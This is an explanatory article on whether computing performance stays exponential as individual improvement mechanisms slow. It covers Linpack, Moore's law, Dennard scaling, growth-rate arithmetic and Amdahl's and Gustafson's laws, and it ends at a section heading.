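# Whether computing performance keeps growing exponentially when individual sources of improvement slow down

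## How computing performance is measured and what has made it grow

Computing performance is the rate at which a computer carries out calculations. The performance of the fastest machines has grown exponentially for decades. Engineers made transistors smaller, ran them at higher clock speeds, put more processors on a chip and more chips in a machine, and designed chips for particular kinds of calculation. Some of these sources of growth have since weakened, and clock speeds largely stopped rising around 2005. One argument is that total performance still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate, so a slowdown in one source only delays the next milestone. Whether that is right depends on which sources of growth remain and how performance is measured.

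### Counting operations

The usual unit of computing performance is the floating-point operation per second, or FLOP/s. A computer stores a floating-point number much as a scientist writes 6.02 × 10^23, with some significant digits and an exponent, so the same format fits very large and very small quantities. Adding or multiplying two such numbers counts as one operation. The TOP500 project, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, counts only operations on 64-bit numbers, according to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This format, called double precision or FP64, carries about 16 decimal digits and is the standard for scientific computing, where rounding errors can accumulate over a long calculation. AI chips mostly work with 16-, 8- or 4-bit numbers.

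Manufacturers often quote a theoretical peak, which they calculate by multiplying clock cycles per second by operations per cycle. TOP500 gives the example of an Intel Itanium 2, a processor from the early 2000s. It ran at 1.5 billion cycles per second and could complete four operations per cycle, for a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s. For a machine with many processors, the peak per processor is multiplied by the number of processors.

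Real programs run below the peak, and TOP500 ranks machines by their measured speed on a test called Linpack. The test began somewhat by accident, as an appendix to a 1979 software manual that listed how long 23 computers took to solve one small matrix problem. In today's version, the machine solves n linear equations in n unknowns, where nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The prescribed method takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the running time. Operators may choose n, and they usually pick the largest problem that fits in memory.

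Because the operation count is fixed in advance, any method that needs fewer operations would inflate the score. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* therefore excludes Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices using on the order of n^2.82 multiplications instead of n³. It also excludes solving the system in lower precision and then refining the answer, and emulating floating-point arithmetic with integers.

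TOP500 (2026) announced that LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, led its November 2026 list. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (TOP500, 2026) gives its score as 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 80 percent of its theoretical peak, on Linpack in double precision, the conventional test for supercomputers. At that rate it would solve ten million linear equations in ten million unknowns in about five minutes. But TOP500 acknowledges that no single number reflects a system's overall performance. On HPCG, a test closer to the data-heavy patterns of many real applications, LineShine reaches 1 percent of its Linpack score. On a variant of Linpack that permits lower precision, the American machine El Capitan, second on the main list, runs about twice as fast as LineShine. A claim about growth in computing performance is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the test and the number format.

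The milestones of the field lie a factor of a thousand apart:

| Name | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| teraflop | 10^12 |
| petaflop | 10^15 |
| exaflop | 10^18 |
| zettaflop | 10^21 |

A one-teraflop machine would need 25 days to do what LineShine does in a second. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists the slowest of the 500 machines on the June 2026 list at 2.66 petaflops. A zettaflop machine would be about 455 times as fast as LineShine.

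### Exponential growth and how it looks on a chart

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. The research group Epoch AI found that the 16-bit performance of AI chips has risen by 36 percent a year. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, where g is the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of performance. Here g is ln 1.36, or 0.31, so performance doubles roughly every 2.3 years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase, such as from a teraflop to a petaflop, takes almost exactly ten doublings.

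The same growth rate can be expressed in several ways. For example, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a regularly updated dashboard, gives the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter as 2.5 times a year, a doubling every nine months, and 0.40 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

On a chart with a linear scale, an exponential curve stays close to the axis for most of its length and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to judge whether growth has slowed. A logarithmic scale puts equal ratios at equal distances, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate. If growth drops to a lower but constant rate, the line bends once and continues straight at a shallower slope. If the percentage rate itself keeps falling, the line keeps bending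 towards the horizontal. Shortly after the first bend, it is impossible to distinguish these two cases from the chart alone.

### The mechanisms

According to its published specifications, LineShine has 45,360 processors, each with 304 cores (complete processing units) that run at 1.55 billion cycles per second. To reach the stated peak of 2.736 exaflops, each core must complete 128 operations per cycle. The Itanium 2, from two decades earlier, ran at practically the same clock speed. LineShine's peak is about 456 million times higher than the Itanium 2's, and nearly all of that increase comes from doing 32 times as much per cycle in almost 14 million cores.

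More generally, designers and builders have drawn on the following mechanisms.

- Smaller transistors let manufacturers fit more of them on the same area of silicon. Density adds no speed by itself; designers have to turn the extra transistors into arithmetic units, memory or cores.
- A higher clock speed gets more steps per second out of the same circuit. Until about 2005 it came almost free with smaller transistors.
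- A core can do more work per clock cycle, for instance by applying one instruction to a whole row of numbers.
- A chip can hold more cores, though programmers then have to divide the work among them, and some work does not divide.
- Specialised chips give up versatility for speed at one kind of task. Graphics processors are the best-known example. Of the 500 systems on the June 2026 list, 276 used such accelerators, by TOP500's count.
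- Builders can put more chips into one machine, provided the network between them keeps up.
- Numbers with fewer bits take less storage and less computation, as Epoch AI notes in its hardware database. Switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on dedicated matrix units brought roughly a tenfold gain, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). None of this gain shows up in the TOP500, because of the 64-bit rule.
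- Operators can supply more electricity. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts.
- Buyers can spend more money. The hardware of Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer of March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion.

The estimate for Colossus comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses data on about 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. Its results also show why one cannot simply multiply all nine mechanisms together. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips per machine and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, which together account for all of that growth. But power use doubled each year while performance per watt grew 1.34-fold, and these also multiply to roughly the same total (2.7, close enough for trends fitted separately). The increases in power and in chips are largely the same growth, because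 the extra electricity runs the extra chips, which the extra money buys.

### Moore's forecast and its first slowdown

The best-known growth rate in computing concerns only the first mechanism on the list. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. He drew a line through only five data points, from chips developed between 1959 and 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

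In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) plotted the number of components per chip, such as transistors and resistors, at which the cost per component was lowest. Adding components to a chip spreads the fixed costs over more of them, until defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the lowest-cost number at about 50 and observed that it had doubled roughly every year. If the doubling continued for ten more years, chips would reach 65,000 components by 1975. Ten doublings take 2^6 (64) to 2^16 (65,536).

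Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, found that the yearly doubling had held. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for another factor of 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", which had reduced the share of the surface wasted on isolation and wiring. This was the largest of the three contributions, but it was nearly used up. The memory chip at the top of Moore's curve was already close to the maximum practical density, and he expected at most another factor of four from better packing.

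Moore saw no such limit near for the other two trends. The defects that kept chips small were not fundamental, so manufacturers could keep reducing them for as long as it paid. Line widths could still shrink by at least as much as they had in the previous fifteen years. He therefore assumed that those two trends would continue, left out the third, and forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

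Moore's numbers can be checked by counting doublings. Greater area had supplied 4.3, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.6, for a total of about 16 in 16 years. Without cleverness, the remaining 9.3 would take the same 16 years, or one doubling every 1.7 years, which Moore rounded slightly cautiously to two. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about 20 years instead of 10, but growth would still be exponential because both remaining factors were growing exponentially. This is the earliest clear case in computing of exponential growth continuing at a slower rate. The forecast worked because Moore had examined the two factors separately and found that both had room to improve. If either had been near its limit, even a two-year doubling would have been too optimistic.

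The slower doubling lasted for decades, but how many depends on whether one counts transistors per dollar or transistors per chip. In *Thermodynamic Computing*, Conte, DeBenedictis and colleagues (2019) still called Moore's law valid in the sense that a dollar bought more transistors every 18 to 24 months. By 2018, Intel's microprocessors had about one-fifteenth as many transistors as Moore's law projected.

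### Four quantities under one name

Conte and colleagues also describe how the popular press came to use "Moore's law" to cover the growth in component counts that Moore described, the faster clocks that smaller transistors allowed, and improvements in processor design. Much of the confusion about whether progress has slowed comes from this usage. At least four quantities need to be distinguished.

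Moore forecast the number of components per chip. Performance per chip depends on how designers use those components and on the clock speed and precision at which the chip runs. Performance per dollar or per watt is that performance divided by the money or power it requires. The performance of the largest machine depends on all of these and on how much a buyer will spend on a single system.

A chip's performance can grow much faster than its performance per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar is only about 37 times as high. The comparison multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself count as an improvement.

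| Quantity | Case | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components per chip | forecast of 1975 | 41% | 2 years | Moore |
| Performance per chip | AI chips, 16-bit | 36% | 2.3 years | Epoch AI |
| Performance per dollar | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Performance per watt | leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 34% | 2.4 years | Pilz and colleagues |
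| Performance of the largest machines | leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit, 2019–2025 | 150% | 9 months | Pilz and colleagues |

The rows cover different periods and partly different chips, so small differences between them mean little. But the gap between the last row and the others is large enough to be meaningful. The largest AI machines have grown far faster than any measure of chip quality because their owners kept buying more chips.

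One of these quantities can stall while another grows quickly. From early 2023 to mid-2024, the performance that a dollar bought in AI chips rose by only about 6 percent a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Over the same period, quarterly spending on the chips Epoch AI tracks rose from under $4 billion to about $27 billion, so the total computing power sold grew rapidly even though price-performance barely improved. On the TOP500 list, the ten fastest machines stayed the same from June to November 2026, while the performance needed for a place in the lower ranks rose, as TOP500 reported. Six months is a short time for the top of that list, though, since its leading figure changes only when someone finishes a bigger machine.

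## The argument and its arithmetic

Several mechanisms contribute to the speed of a large machine, so losing one need not stop growth. Erik DeBenedictis, a supercomputer researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, made this case in *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI. He estimated that shrinking transistors would multiply the computation a dollar buys by about 10^12 between 1965 and 2020. For the years after 2020, he listed ten kinds of advance, including more parallelism, better algorithms, new accelerators and logic circuits that waste less energy. He guessed that each might improve performance by a factor of 10 to 100. If the average factor is about 30, or 10^1.5, all ten together give 10^15. Two could fail completely and the other eight would still match the earlier 10^12.

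DeBenedictis added that this path would be expensive and that an application able to use only some of the ten advances could still run into a limit.

### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Performance is a product of several factors, and a different mechanism improves each one.
2. Each factor grows by a roughly constant percentage a year.
3. One mechanism slows down or stops.
4. The other mechanisms carry on at their old rates.

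If all four premises hold, performance still grows exponentially, but by a smaller constant percentage than before. Milestones such as the exaflop and the zettaflop still arrive at equal intervals, but the intervals are longer. This conclusion follows from the premises by arithmetic, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### From growth rates to milestone intervals

Suppose performance P is the product of three factors, A × B × C. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

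ln P = ln A + ln B + ln C

The yearly increase in ln P, g, is therefore the sum of the yearly increases in the three logarithms. If A stops improving, its term becomes zero and g falls to the sum of the other two, which is still positive.

A thousandfold increase raises ln P by ln(1000), or 6.908. At a constant g, the milestone interval is

T = ln(1000) / g

Take three mechanisms that grow by 25, 20 and 20 percent a year. Together they multiply performance by 1.25 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.8, so the total grows by 80 percent a year (adding the percentages would give only 65). In logarithms, g is 0.223 + 0.182 + 0.182 = 0.588 after rounding, and 6.908 / 0.588 gives 11.8 years per thousandfold. Now let the 25 percent mechanism stop, and later one of the others:

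| Mechanisms still growing | Growth per year | g | Years per thousandfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 80% | 0.588 | 11.8 |
| Two, at 20% each | 44% | 0.365 | 18.9 |
| One, at 20% | 20% | 0.182 | 37.9 |

Losing a mechanism that supplied a share s of g multiplies the interval by 1/(1 − s). The 25 percent mechanism supplied 38 percent of g, so losing it lengthens the interval by a factor of 1.6. The next loss halves the remaining g and doubles the interval. A partial slowdown lengthens the interval less. If the first mechanism slows from 25 to 10 percent a year instead of stopping, the total still grows by 58 percent a year and the interval is 15 years.

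Growth remains exponential after the first mechanism is lost, but the delay accumulates. Starting from an exaflop, performance reaches a zettaflop about 7 years late and the next thousandfold increase about 14 years late. After 30 years, it is roughly 800 times lower than it would have been, a large loss for anyone who needs a given amount of computing by a given date.

The same arithmetic works outside computing. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (Shiltsev, 2011) applies it to the Tevatron, a particle collider near Chicago. The collider's luminosity, which sets the rate of collisions, is a product of several quantities. Shiltsev split it into the number of protons, the number of antiprotons and how tightly the beams were squeezed. Between 2002 and 2007 these contributed about 0.05, 0.36 and 0.16 a year to the logarithm of luminosity, a total of 0.57. The measured total was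 0.50. The two figures would agree in an exact product, and Shiltsev states the rule as an upper bound, in which the whole grows at most as fast as the sum of its parts' growth rates.

Shiltsev found that the performance of the fastest computers grew by a factor of e (2.718) every 1.6 years, while the number of transistors per chip grew by the same factor every 2.7 years. The corresponding values of g are 0.63 and 0.37. The two fits cover different years, but they suggest that about two-fifths of the growth in performance came from something other than transistor counts. Growth in transistor counts alone would have taken nearly 19 years to raise performance a thousandfold, instead of 11.

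*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) gives an example from inside the chip. Before about 2005, each new generation of chips had a clock speed about 40 percent higher and twice as many transistors. By a rule of thumb, doubling the transistors improves performance by a factor of the square root of two, or 41 percent. Together, the two gains improved performance by a factor of 1.4 × 1.41 = 1.97, nearly doubling it. Without the faster clock, doubling performance takes two generations instead of one, and a thousandfold gain takes about 20 instead of 10.

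### When the growth rate keeps falling

The premises allow g to drop and then stay constant at a new rate. If g keeps falling, the conclusion can be false even though performance never stops improving.

If total growth starts at 80 percent a year, as in the example, but g halves every ten years, growth falls to 34 percent a year after one decade, 16 percent after two and 8 percent after three. The total rise in ln P over unlimited time is the area under the curve of g, which is 0.588 × 10 / ln 2 = 8.48. Since e^8.48 is about 4,800, performance approaches but never exceeds about 4,800 times its starting value. The first thousandfold increase takes about 24 years, and a second never happens because it would require a millionfold increase in all. This path is a Gompertz curve, one of the S-curves that *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) examined as forecasting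 tools.

In a gentler decline, g falls in proportion to 1/t. Adding up g = k/t over time gives ln P = k ln t plus a constant, so performance grows as t^k, a power law. Starting at t = 10 with k = 5.88 allows a comparison with the previous case, because growth again begins at 80 percent a year and g again halves in the first decade. The next halving takes 20 years and the one after that takes 40. A power law has no ceiling, so performance eventually reaches every milestone, but each interval between milestones is 3.2 times as long as the one before.

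| Course of g | First thousandfold | Second thousandfold | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, at 44% a year | 18.9 years | 18.9 years later | none |
| Starts at 80% a year, falls as 1/t | 22 years | 73 years later | none |
| Starts at 80% a year, halves every ten years | 24 years | never | about 4,800-fold |

All three cases reach the first thousandfold increase at nearly the same time, so reaching one milestone is weak evidence that the next will follow.

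Computation per dollar could plausibly end up following a power law if production stopped growing. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared two rules using cost data on 62 technologies. Under a generalised Moore's law, costs fall exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, they fall as a power of cumulative production, the total quantity manufactured so far. The two rules predicted costs almost equally well because production had grown roughly exponentially, in which case they give the same curve. If factories instead make the same quantity every year, cumulative production rises in a straight line. Under Wright's law, computation per dollar then follows a power of time and g falls as 1/t, so exponential improvement depends on an expanding market.

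Zhang proposes a milder decline for computing, with g falling as 1/ln t. Performance then grows more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power law. If t is counted from 1943, as in Zhang's fit to transistor density, 1/ln t falls by only about a fifth between 1975 and 2022. Zhang's charts show this curve fitting chip performance and the combined performance of the TOP500 machines better than a constant rate does. However, Zhang does not test the difference statistically, and such a gradual decline is hard to distinguish from a constant growth rate that dropped once.

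The value of g can also fall when all the factors multiply exactly as the argument requires. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) proved this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* for a product of S-curves that flatten one after another at equal intervals. They were studying AI capabilities, but the theorem holds for any such product. The product grows exponentially until the first S-curve flattens. Unless new factors are added, the growth rate then declines as one factor after another levels off, and once the last has passed its midpoint, the product is within a factor of four of its ceiling.

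In the three-mechanism example, suppose the mechanisms stop after 10, 20 and 30 years. Growth is 80 percent a year in the first decade, 44 percent in the second, 20 percent in the third, and zero after that. The total gain is about 85,000-fold, which falls short of a second thousandfold increase. But someone looking at the chart in year 19 would see nine years of steady 44 percent growth and might reasonably conclude that the slower exponential had arrived.

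### Why a short record cannot settle it

Suppose growth has just dropped to 44 percent a year, and then either stays there or slows, with g halving every ten years. After five years, performance has risen 6.2-fold if growth is steady and 4.7-fold if it slows, a gap of less than one year's growth. With steady growth, performance reaches a thousand times its starting level in 18.9 years, but with slowing growth it levels off at about 190 times.

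Real records are also noisy. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied costs for 53 technologies and modelled Moore's law as a random walk with drift. In this model, costs follow an average trend, but each year's random shock shifts the starting point for all later years, so errors accumulate. Most of their records had only 15 or 20 data points, too few for the standard test of whether such shocks are permanent.

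The same model gives a rough estimate of how long it would take to tell the two paths in the example apart. If the yearly rise in ln P scatters around its average with a standard deviation of 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, five years of data determine the average to within about 0.09, but the averages of the two paths differ by only 0.06. After 15 years the difference is 0.14 and the uncertainty is 0.05, which is enough to tell them apart with some confidence.

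Sandberg and colleagues explain that early observations of an S-curve give a lot of information about its growth rate but very little about its ceiling. They construct a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Below that point, no number of error-free measurements could distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. In practice, they found, S-curves fitted to incomplete data tend to place the turning point close to the present, regardless of when the fit is made.

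In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) fitted several models to the transistor density of Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. An exponential whose doubling time rose from 17 months to 33 months scored −26 on a measure that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Two successive S-curves scored −40 and six scored −46. The exponential also underestimated every data point after 1999. The S-curves describe the past better, but that does not make their last plateau a good forecast, for the reason Sandberg and colleagues give.

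Exponential growth can also be mistaken for an S-curve. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), the two often look alike over short periods when the data are noisy, but not over longer ones. *What Next?*, a 1999 agenda for computing research, found that growth had sped up, with the doubling time of performance per price falling from seven years before transistors to 2.3 years and then to one year.

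*The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019) used TOP500 data to predict that measured supercomputer performance would saturate at around 0.35 exaflops, but LineShine has since exceeded that level by a factor of six. The paper also criticised other researchers for extending the trend in a straight line to zettascale machines in little more than a decade. When the growth of the whole TOP500 list slowed, TOP500 co-author Erich Strohmaier blamed the end of Dennard scaling, as The Next Platform (2019) reported. Losing that one mechanism is consistent with growth that stays exponential at a slower rate, but Zhang's steadily falling rate fits much the same data.

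Fitting curves to totals is therefore unlikely to settle the question, but examining each mechanism separately, as Moore did in 1975, is more likely to.

### Decades of growth or endless growth

The argument supports a weak claim, that growth stays exponential for some decades after a source of improvement slows, and a strong claim, that it stays exponential indefinitely.

The strong claim is false for any physical machine. In a 2003 talk to chip engineers (*Moore Transcript*), Moore said that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially forever. *Universal Limits on Computation* concludes that Moore's law cannot continue unabated for more than 600 years, because the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much information anyone could ever process. With a doubling every 18 months, that is 400 doublings, or a factor of about 10^120. A limit so remote does not show whether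 growth will continue over the next few decades. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes Moore's law as a law of human ingenuity rather than of nature, and notes that engineers may never get near the physical limits.

The weak claim requires much less. Thirty years of growth at 44 percent a year multiplies performance by about 56,000, so in the three-mechanism example, each of the two remaining mechanisms would have to improve about 240-fold. Engineers can compare that figure with what they know of each mechanism.

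Slower growth also takes longer to use up a fixed amount of room for improvement. If DeBenedictis is right that a 10^15-fold improvement remains possible, it would take 59 years to reach at 80 percent growth a year and 95 years at 44 percent. But his estimate was for computations per dollar, and he offered it as a guess.

### Five conditions

For real computers, even the weak claim depends on five conditions.

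1. The factors have to multiply. In practice one slow part can hold back the rest. If a tenth of a program's running time goes to work that processors cannot share, no number of extra processors will make the program more than ten times as fast. Double counting, as with extra chips and the electricity that runs them, also inflates the sum.

2. The other mechanisms must not depend on the one that slowed. As Farmer and Lafond point out, smaller transistors also brought higher speed, lower power consumption and cheaper manufacturing, so a slowdown there could affect several factors together. In the example, if losing the 25 percent mechanism also halves g for one of the other two, total growth falls to 31 percent instead of 44, and a thousandfold takes 25 years instead of 18.9.

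3. The remaining mechanisms have to keep their rates, or new ones have to replace them. The Tevatron is a warning here. About 30 separate improvements, averaging 14 percent each, raised its luminosity 50-fold over a decade. But growth dropped from about 65 percent a year before 2007 to about 12 percent afterwards. Shiltsev attributes slowdowns of this kind to teams running out of ideas or resources.

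4. Money and power must be able to keep growing. Reed (2011), in *Nothing Lasts Forever*, observed that TOP500 systems had outpaced single processors largely because they kept getting bigger, and argued that this could not last. The AI supercomputers studied by Pilz and colleagues depend on it even more, since their hardware cost has roughly doubled every year along with their power use. If their power supply stopped growing and only energy efficiency kept improving, at its recent 34 percent a year, a thousandfold would take almost 24 years instead of 7.5.

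5. The yardstick has to stay the same. In a forecast that it calls realistic yet optimistic, *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (2023) expects a machine that performs 10^21 operations per second in 2032, but one that reaches a zettaflop in double precision only in 2037. If people start counting the easier operations partway through, the milestone arrives five years earlier without any machine having become faster.

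## Why faster clocks gave way to more processors

Clock speed is the clearest case of a source of improvement that stopped growing. The IBM PC of 1981 ran at about 5 million cycles per second (5 megahertz). By 2000, desktop processors ran at about 2 billion (2 gigahertz), a 400-fold increase in 19 years, or 37 percent a year. Soon afterwards, clock speeds levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz. At the old rate, a processor in 2026 would run at about 7,000 gigahertz. The largest machines kept getting faster because their builders added processors instead.

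### How smaller transistors allowed faster clocks

A transistor on a chip is a switch. The voltage on its gate, an electrode on top of a thin insulating layer, controls whether current flows through the silicon underneath. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink this switch while keeping it working. Their method divides the voltage and every dimension, including the thickness of the insulation, by a factor κ, and multiplies the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and electrons move through the smaller device at the same speed.

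The rest follows step by step:

1. The current through each transistor falls by κ.
2. Capacitance, the charge a circuit stores per volt, also falls by κ. The area shrinks by κ², but thinner insulation makes up for part of that.
3. The switching delay is capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it falls by κ, and the clock can run κ times as fast.
4. The power of each circuit is voltage times current, so it falls by κ².
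5. The area of each circuit falls by κ² too, so power per unit of area does not change.

The scheme was so valuable because of its fifth step. Chipmakers typically cut dimensions by 30 percent per generation, which makes κ about 1.4. Each generation before 2005 therefore had twice as many transistors and a 40 percent faster clock, on a chip that ran no hotter than the old one. Dennard and colleagues tested the scheme with κ = 5, shrinking a transistor from 5 micrometres to 1, and the measured currents and voltages scaled much as predicted.

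*Opportunities and Challenges for Next Generation Computing* (Hager, Hill and Yelick, 2015) illustrates what three decades of shrinking achieved. A Cray-2 supercomputer of the 1980s delivered nearly 2 gigaflops and drew almost 200 kilowatts. By 2015, a device with similar performance fitted in a pocket and drew less than 10 watts.

### Why leakage ended it

Dennard and colleagues had already pointed out the weakness in their 1974 paper. A transistor switches on at a threshold gate voltage. Below that voltage, some current still leaks through, falling exponentially at a rate that depends on temperature rather than the transistor's size. They considered lowering the temperature by a factor of κ, but this would have upset the other scaling rules, and they wanted devices that worked at room temperature. They accepted the leakage and flagged it mainly as a concern for memory chips, which have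 to hold their charge.

Their large transistor had a threshold of about 2 volts and the small one about 0.4 volts. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, leakage grows tenfold for every 60 millivolts the threshold drops. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts therefore multiplies leakage by about 2,000. By the early 2000s a processor had tens or hundreds of millions of transistors, and they leaked even when idle. The insulation had also become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it.

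The supply voltage largely stopped falling because designers could no longer lower the threshold voltage much, and the supply has to stay well above the threshold for a transistor to switch quickly. The computer architect John Hennessy (2020) gives the power of a switching circuit as frequency × CV², where C is capacitance and V is voltage. Suppose dimensions shrink by a factor of 1.4, the clock speeds up by 1.4 and the voltage stays the same. The lower capacitance and the higher frequency cancel, so each transistor draws as much power as before. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so heat per unit of area doubles with every generation, and even at a fixed clock speed it rises by 40 percent.

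According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), processors' power consumption had reached a level at which further increases made little economic sense. Transistors continued to shrink, but a chip could now hold more of them than it could run at once. Engineers call the part that has to stay switched off dark silicon.

### Several cores, then graphics processors

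In May 2004 Intel cancelled its latest single-core project to concentrate on chips with several cores, as *a look back at single threaded cpu performance* (2012) recounts. The reason follows from Hennessy's formula. Within a limited range, a chip can run at a lower voltage when its clock speed is lower. If voltage falls in proportion to clock speed, power falls with the cube of the clock speed, so a core at 80 percent of full speed needs 51 percent of the power. Two such cores use about as much power as one core at full speed and do 1.6 times as much work, provided the work can be divided between them.

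Designers had another reason to stop improving the single core. Since the 1980s they had made cores run several instructions at once and start later ones before earlier ones had finished. Such a core has to guess which way the program will go at each branch. A core that handles four instructions per cycle in 15 stages has up to 60 instructions in progress, and about 15 of them are branches. To waste work only 10 percent of the time, it must guess each branch correctly 99.3 percent of the time, because 0.993^15 is 0.90. Few general-purpose programs are that predictable. In one set of tests on an Intel Core i7, 19 percent of the instructions were wasted on average.

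Graphics processors go further in the same direction. Drawing an image means doing the same arithmetic on many points, so these chips devote most of their area to arithmetic units and much less to making a single sequence of instructions run fast. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* describes how they became general-purpose processors in the late 2000s, when supercomputer builders wanted a thousandfold gain in ten years and conventional processors used too much power to deliver it. The article attributes their success mainly to fast memory, since most scientific programs spend their time waiting for data. Fugaku, a Japanese machine without graphics processors, matched them on many workloads because its ordinary processors had fast memory and instructions that work on long rows of numbers.

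### Amdahl's law

Adding cores can fully replace raising clock speed only if doubling the cores doubles the work done in the same time. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, questioned this long before the industry relied on it. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), he argued that part of every program has to run in sequence. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he put this part at about 40 percent of the instructions in programs of the time. He thought programmers might halve it but would probably never cut it to a third of its size, so parallel machines would gain a factor of five to seven at most.

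The formula that bears his name came from later authors. Let a program take one unit of time on one processor, and let s be the share of that time that goes to serial work. With N processors, the serial part still takes s and the rest takes (1 − s)/N, so the speed-up is

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

A program might need 100 minutes on one processor, including 10 minutes of serial work that cannot be split among processors. Ten processors cut the other 90 minutes to 9, so the program takes 19 minutes and runs 5.3 times as fast. A hundred processors cut the total to 10.9 minutes, and a million cut it to just over 10. No number of processors can cut it below 10 minutes, because the serial work still takes that long.

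This directly violates the condition that factors multiply. Going from 10 to 20 processors makes the program 31 percent faster, but going from 100 to 200 makes it only 4 percent faster. If the number of processors grows exponentially over time, S follows a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, with a ceiling of 1/s. A mechanism can therefore keep growing exponentially while contributing less and less to the total.

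The law applies to any improvement that speeds up only part of a job. Lecture slides from the OpenPOWER Foundation give the example of a server that spends 60 percent of its time waiting for data to come in or go out. A processor ten times as fast makes the server only 1.56 times as fast.

### Gustafson's reply

In 1988 a team at Sandia National Laboratories reported nearly perfect speed-ups for three scientific problems on a machine with 1,024 processors. The computer pioneer Gordon Bell had offered a prize for a speed-up of at least 200 on a real problem, and the team won it. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a NASA report from May 1988, newspaper stories suggested the team had disproved Amdahl's law.

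Gustafson argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that people who get a larger machine usually run a larger problem on it, with a finer grid or more detail, for about as long as before. The parallel work grows with the machine, while the serial part, such as loading the program, stays roughly the same.

Suppose a job takes an hour on 1,000 processors and 6 minutes of that are serial. A single processor would need those 6 minutes plus 54 × 1,000 minutes for the rest. That is 54,006 minutes, so the speed-up is 900. In general, with s now standing for the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, the speed-up is

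S = s + (1 − s)N

| Processors | Amdahl, 10% serial on one processor | Gustafson, 10% serial on the parallel machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 90.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 900.1 |

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* traces the apparent contradiction between the two columns to their different definitions of the serial share. In the one-hour job, serial work takes 10 percent of the time on the parallel machine but only 6 of 54,006 minutes, or 0.011 percent, on a single processor. With a serial share of 0.011 percent, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 900.

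Which law matters depends on whether the task is fixed. Someone who wants the same answer sooner faces Amdahl's limit. For example, simulations of moving molecules advance in tiny time steps, and each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors make it possible to simulate more molecules but help much less in simulating a longer stretch of time. Climate modellers can make better use of a larger machine. Hager and colleagues estimate that resolving individual cloud systems would take hundreds of times more computing, and much of that extra work comes from additional grid cells, which can be divided among processors.

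*Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* attributes most of the speed-up on modern supercomputers to problems that grow with the machine. The Linpack benchmark is one example, since operators choose the size of the problem. A machine with 100 times the memory can hold a system with 10 times as many equations, which takes 1,000 times as many operations to solve. As the problem grows, fixed overhead takes up a smaller share of the running time.

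Training AI models is only partly parallel. Within each training step, chips process different examples at the same time and then combine their results, but the steps have to run one after another. *Finally, how many efficiencies the supercomputers have?* (Végh, 2020) cites experiments on neural networks in which the speed-up for a fixed task stalled after a few dozen machines. AI companies have mostly avoided this limit by using larger clusters to train larger models on more data, which is Gustafson's case. The limit would matter again if a company wanted to train the same model in a tenth of the time.

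### A predicted ceiling for supercomputers

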